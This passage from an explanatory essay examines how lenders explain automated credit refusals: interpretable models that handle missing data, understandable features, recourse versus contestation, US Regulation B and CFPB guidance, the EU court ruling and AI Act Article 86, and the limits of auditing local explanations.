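The first sum adds the ordinary curves for the questions the applicant answered. The second adds a fixed amount *m*ⱼ for each question *j* she left blank. The third adjusts the curve for another feature *k* when *j* is blank, so the model can rely more on her savings if it has no information about her job. The bank can print each adjustment next to the original curve so that she can see how much the blank counted against her.

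The number of possible adjustments grows quickly with the number of features. With 23 features, there are 23 curves, 23 fixed amounts and 23 × 22 = 506 adjustments to other curves. M-GAM therefore penalizes every nonzero coefficient. On the FICO credit data, a version with 20 coefficients was more accurate than various much denser models. Across four real datasets, no alternative, including random forests trained on imputed data, did substantially better than M-GAM.

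McTavish and colleagues also prove that filling in missing values can reduce accuracy even if every filled value is correct. For example, people who have just lost a job may be more likely to leave the length of their last job blank. Filling in the true length would then remove a clue that they had lost it. The FICO data distinguishes three kinds of missing value, including one for people whose credit report the lender didn't look up or couldn't find, and M-GAM can treat each kind differently.

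This approach can fail when the reasons for blanks change. If the bank makes the job question compulsory, or a new website makes it easy to overlook, a blank will no longer mean what it meant in the training data. McTavish and colleagues acknowledge that patterns of missing data are especially vulnerable to such changes, but argue that a readable model at least lets people notice and correct the problem.

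### Choosing columns that people understand

An analyst can also consider readers when choosing the features. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, developed a questionnaire that measures how well people think they understand a feature. Their paper *Improving Explanations* first tested it on real data and showed that developers can't always predict how people will rate a feature. In the phone company data, people rated whether the customer has a partner as the hardest feature to understand. In a set of medical records, it was hearing in the left ear. The researchers suspect that people understood the words but not how the features were measured or coded.

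In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) used new ratings of how well people understood features to choose which ones a model would use. From the eight or nine most predictive features in each dataset, they trained one random forest on the five that people understood best and another on the five most predictive. In the medical data, where the task is to identify smokers, the first forest used age and weight instead of serum creatinine and GTP (a liver enzyme).

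Choosing understandable features over the most predictive ones hardly changed accuracy in this test. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy for each class, was 75.25% with the understandable features and 75.35% with the most predictive ones on the phone company data, and 75.54% and 75.40% on the medical data. But both versions had only five features. Untuned forests trained on all 24 medical features averaged 83.1%, so the five-feature limit seems to have lowered accuracy on the medical data by nearly eight percentage points. There was no such loss on the phone company data, where untuned forests with all 19 features averaged 73.3%.

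The researchers then turned SHAP values from both versions into short texts. Sixty participants saw pairs of these explanations and picked the one they understood better. The estimated chance of picking the version with understandable features was 64.5% for the phone company data and 71.6% for the medical data, both clearly above 50%. Another 59 people rated the explanations separately on a scale from 10 to 50. The understandable versions scored 1.03 points higher on the phone company data and 0.08 points higher on the medical data, but neither difference was statistically significant.

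People may notice a small improvement more easily when they see both versions side by side, but someone who receives a decision will see only one. The two texts also described different models, so a bank would have to retrain its model to get this benefit, not just reword its explanations. Rossberg and colleagues measured how well people felt they understood the texts and left tests of actual understanding to future studies.

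## Whether an explanation answers the question of the person affected

Rossberg and colleagues asked people how well they understood an explanation, but a refused applicant has to act on the one she is given. Neither the anchors study nor the experiments on AI-assisted decisions tested whether an explanation helps someone get a wrong refusal reversed, so we have to infer what each kind of explanation would let her do.

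### Changing a decision or contesting it

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish two responses to a refused loan application. In recourse, the applicant accepts that the bank judged her correctly and asks what she could change so that she would get the loan and repay it. In contestation, she believes that she would have repaid the loan and looks for evidence that the bank made a mistake.

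Attributions are a poor guide to recourse. Our applicant's attributions at the simple bank account for the 0.13 gap between her score and the average applicant's. They leave out the threshold, which she needs only another 0.10 to reach. A counterfactual gives her a target, such as a balance of $14,000. If the bank shows her its formula, she can work out every target, including combinations such as $10,000 more income and $5,000 more savings. She can also see that saving more than she needs won't hurt her.

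Neither a counterfactual nor the formula shows whether the change would make her more likely to repay. A week's loan from a relative would get her the score she needs, but by Freiesleben and colleagues' definition this isn't successful recourse, because it would change only the bank's decision.

For contestation, she first needs to know what would count as a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues hold the bank to its own standards, partly because most disputes end in negotiation and never reach a court. The bank wants to lend to people who will repay. It can't know who they are, so it accepts some risk and lends when the probability of repayment, given an applicant's features, is above a threshold τ. A refusal can therefore be wrong in two ways:

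- She would in fact have repaid. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a refusal normatively contestable.
- The true probability of repayment for people with her features is above τ, but the model put it below. They call this epistemically contestable.

For example, if 60% of people with her features repay, but the model estimates 40% and the bank lends only when the estimate is above 50%, then the refusal is a mistake of the second kind, even if she would have defaulted.

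### Why a strange explanation doesn't overturn a refusal

Many scholars expect explanations to help people contest decisions by exposing absurdities. If an explanation shows a loan applicant that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances, she can object that this makes no sense. Freiesleben and colleagues examine how much such an objection proves, granting that her intuition is correct.

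Suppose the simple bank refuses someone who earns $50,000 and has $13,990 in savings, and the counterfactual shows that $14,000 would have been enough. He objects that ten dollars shouldn't decide a loan. If he and an otherwise identical applicant with $14,000 should get the same decision, then one of the two decisions is wrong, but it could be the approval. Any bank that applies a threshold to a continuous score will produce such pairs, so they are little evidence of who deserved a loan.

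LIME gives even weaker grounds. Say its surrogate has a slope of −0.005 per thousand dollars of income, although repayment really becomes more likely as income rises. The slope could simply be a bad fit. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that it reveals a real error if the altered inputs all lie close to the applicant, the method draws each feature independently, and

average squared error of the surrogate < variance of (slope × income).

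If the altered incomes have a standard deviation of $4,000, the income term has a standard deviation of 0.02. The surrogate's typical error then has to be below 0.02 to show that the model's output sometimes falls as income rises, because a line that slopes down can't come that close to a model whose output never falls. Even so, the applicant learns only that the model's estimate is off for somebody near her. The model might give that person a 30% chance of repaying instead of 35%, and the bank would refuse them either way. Freiesleben and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about anchors that conflict with what a person regards as a sufficient reason.

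A readable model removes doubt about whether the explanation matches the model, but it doesn't settle whether the model is wrong about the applicant. If she earns $50,000 and the bank's published income curve falls between $45,000 and $50,000, she can see the fall, but not whether the curve is too low at her income or too high at $45,000. Nearly every model is wrong somewhere, so the bank can admit the fault and still defend its decision about her by placing the error at $45,000.

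### Evidence that could overturn it

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three better kinds of evidence. The simplest is evidence that the data were wrong. Suppose our applicant really has $14,000 in her account, and a clerk dropped the first digit. With the correct figure she scores 0.50 and gets the loan. To resist this evidence, the bank would have to argue that its own model is unreliable. She needs to see the data the bank used and find out how the model would have scored the correct data. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend letting people run a limited number of altered records through the model. If the model is a readable formula, she can calculate the score herself. An attribution might suggest which entries to check first, although in Shanklin and colleagues' example the notice based on Shapley values left out the entry that was worth checking.

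She may also have evidence that the model doesn't consider, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Similarly, a student accused of cheating could produce early drafts of an essay. A human decision-maker can take such evidence into account, but a model with fixed features can't. No explanation of the model will supply this evidence, though a list of the features it uses would show her what the model leaves out.

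The third kind is disagreement among equally good models. Imagine that the bank repeats its training process 100 times, varying only choices that it had no strong reason to make one way or the other, such as the random seed. Seventy of the models refuse our applicant and 30 approve her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that

chance that a model trained this way is wrong about her ≥ the smaller of the two shares,

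or 30% here, provided that her data are correct. The proof is short. If she should get the loan, the 70 refusals are wrong, and if she shouldn't, the 30 approvals are.

They want banks to report this figure to each applicant. She would learn something from it that no attribution shows, but she could easily misread it as the probability that this refusal was wrong. It measures how unreliable the training process is for people like her. If refusing her is correct, then the bank's model got her case right, even though 30 other models would not have. The figure gives her a good reason to ask for a second look, but it doesn't settle what the second look should conclude. The figure applies equally to readable models.

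### What American lenders have to tell applicants

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are refused credit to a statement of specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, the statement must give the principal reasons, and "you failed to reach a qualifying score" is not enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, states in its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant.

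Our applicant's notice could therefore read "income; account balance". She would then know which entries to check for errors, but not how much more she would have to save or even, strictly, whether her balance was too low or too high.

The interpretation accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants. Or it can compare her with people who scored at or just above the pass mark. Suppose the simple bank's barely successful applicants average $66,000 in income and $6,000 in savings:

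| Comparison group | Her shortfall on income | Her shortfall on savings |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Applicants who barely passed | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Savings are the main reason by the first method and income by the second, and both methods are lawful. The difference hardly matters with two features, because the notice can list both, but with 50 the choice of group can determine which four the notice lists for her.

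For an additive score like this one, the first row equals her SHAP values with the signs reversed. If features interact, individual factors have no separate points to compare. Lenders can then use Shapley values, as the Wells Fargo researchers proposed, but they have to argue that the results are "substantially similar" to those of the accepted methods.

Under the interpretation, a lender that has enough data to score an application despite a missing answer can't give the missing information as a reason for refusing. It also can't leave out any factor that was a principal reason. These rules seem to conflict when a model learns from missing answers. In the earlier example, our applicant lost 0.048 for not saying how long she had been in her job. If that were one of the largest items in her explanation, the bank apparently couldn't give it as a reason, even though it would be accurate.

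### Two circulars and their withdrawal

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB said that lenders have the same duty to give specific reasons whatever technology they use. A lender therefore may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from stating those reasons accurately, and not understanding its own model is no defence. In an endnote, the CFPB added that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate a model, that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, and that this may be impossible for less interpretable models.

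A second circular, CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), said that a lender couldn't tick the nearest item on the agency's checklist of sample reasons if it wasn't the real reason. If a model refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of shop.

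The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it gave general reasons for all the withdrawals and didn't argue that either circular had misread the law. The agency wanted to keep only guidance that was necessary and that reduced the burden on companies, and it was cutting back its own enforcement. It described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final".

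The circulars were never binding, so the underlying duties remain. The statute still requires specific reasons, and Regulation B and its official interpretation still require the principal ones, accurately described. The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, with effect from 21 July. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists three main changes, which concern indirect discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, not refusal notices. Lenders have lost a plain warning that an unvalidated SHAP or LIME explanation may not meet the standard. I think the warning still follows from the rule that reasons must describe the factors actually scored, but a regulator or a court would now have to draw that conclusion itself.

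Colorado is going further than federal law on one point. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), banks there must, from 1 January 2027, disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to deny them a loan or account, and give them a way to correct inaccuracies. An applicant whose savings were recorded with a digit missing would find this more useful than a ranking of features.

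### What European law requires

In the leading European case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had breached the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) by not giving the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved". A second court, which had to enforce that finding, asked the EU's Court of Justice what information the company had to provide.

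According to the press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on 27 February 2025 that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the customer understand which of her personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result.

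Each kind of explanation meets part of this standard. A counterfactual, or a short table of scores at different incomes, shows how different data would affect the result. A LIME surrogate meets the standard less well, since its formula is not the procedure that the company applied. A bank with a readable model can describe the real procedure, but publishing the formula alone would not be enough.

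The Court also held that a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law may not impose a general rule excluding access to trade secrets. The ruling weakens the argument that a model must stay a black box because its owner needs to protect it.

Freiesleben and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence and argue that European data-protection law already gives people some rights to them. The EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 86*, applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can obtain "clear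 and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

This wording covers more than an explanation of a score. At the simple bank, the threshold of 0.5 is surely a main element of the refusal, and no attribution includes it. If an employee reviewed the score and could have overruled it, that is part of the system's role in the procedure. The European consumer organisation BEUC goes further, arguing in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The legal article doesn't state this requirement, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right to an explanation.

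It is unclear when the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act takes effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the amendment delayed the rules for high-risk systems in areas such as employment and access to essential services from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, doesn't list Article 86 among the delayed provisions, so the right has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify these systems as high-risk are delayed, so an applicant who invokes Article 86 before December 2027 may be told that no system yet counts as high-risk.

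### Explanations from an interested party

These laws leave the bank to write the explanation, and the bank may not want the applicant to succeed. Bordt, Finck and colleagues argued in 2022 that post-hoc explanations fail to achieve their purpose in such adversarial contexts. Even without lying, the bank can change the reasons it gives by choosing a different comparison group, neighbourhood width or set of age bins.

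An applicant can't check her explanation on her own, but many applicants could compare theirs. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) works out how much this would achieve. In its framework, *n* people drawn at random pool their records and the decisions and explanations they received, but they can't submit invented applicants or look inside the model.

They treat a local explanation as a pair: a region *R* around the person, and a simple rule *g* that is supposed to match the model *f* inside it. An anchor fits this description exactly. If our applicant's is "income under $55,000 and savings under $6,000: refused", the pool can look for other people who meet both conditions and check whether the bank refused them too. The error of her explanation is

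*L* = P( *g*(*z*) ≠ *f*(*z*), given that *z* is in *R* ),

where *z* is another random applicant. The auditor picks an acceptable error γ, such as 5%, and tries to estimate the share of all applicants whose explanations exceed it.

Whether the audit works depends on how many people the regions contain. Let λ be the share of applicants in the smallest region. If λ is one in a thousand, a pool of 10,000 people will have about ten in that region. If it is one in a million, the region will almost certainly contain only the person who received the explanation, and her own decision agrees with the rule automatically. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for any auditing method there is some model and some set of explanations for which the auditor needs roughly 1/λ people or more. With fewer, the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time. They also give a method that succeeds with a number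 of people proportional to 1/λ when λ is small.

The proof shows that an auditor cannot make up for having only two or three people in each region by combining evidence from many regions. It constructs models whose explanations are bad for about half of all applicants, and others whose explanations are bad for slightly more than half. The two kinds produce data that look the same until the auditor has seen a certain number of people in the same region.

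The share of applicants in a region shrinks quickly as features are added. Suppose the features are independent, and a region includes the half of applicants closest to our applicant on each one. It contains one applicant in 1,024 with 10 features, and about one in a million with 20. Even a region that includes 90% of applicants on each feature contains about one in 38,000 with 100 features.

An analyst can't always avoid this by choosing larger regions. In Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's example, the data lie on three spheres, one inside another, and the model gives the middle sphere a different answer from the other two. An explanation consists of a ball around the case and a flat boundary that separates the two answers. A large ball takes in so much of the curved spheres that no flat boundary fits. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for any case on the outer sphere, the explanation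 either is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in its ball or covers at most 3^(1−*d*) of all the data, where *d* is the number of features. With 20 features, that share is less than one in a billion.

Real applicants don't lie on spheres, and the general theorem is about the worst case. A pool could still catch a careless bank, because a single approved applicant who meets the conditions of a supposedly exact anchor would refute it. The anchors method also searches for wide regions, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that people can audit anchors on tables with few features. But the worst case matters when the bank chooses both the model and the explanations. A pool may find no contradictions only because nobody else was in the regions.

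SHAP falls outside the framework because its values don't include a region or a rule for other people. Applicants who pooled their SHAP values and scores could check that each person's values add up to their score minus the same average, but passing that test proves little.

A published readable model is much easier to check because it applies to every applicant. Applicants who pool their records can each run their own through the formula and compare the result with the decision they received. If the bank secretly used a different model that changed the outcome for 1% of applicants, 300 pooled records would have a 95% chance of including at least one discrepancy.

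Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg see an outside auditor with more access to the model as the only way forward for banks that won't publish. Even a successful audit would show only that the explanations match the model, and they could still mislead in other ways. The Court of Justice's ruling already allows an authority or a court to see what a company keeps secret, but the task of that authority or court is to decide how much of the information the customer may have, not to test whether the explanations she received are true.
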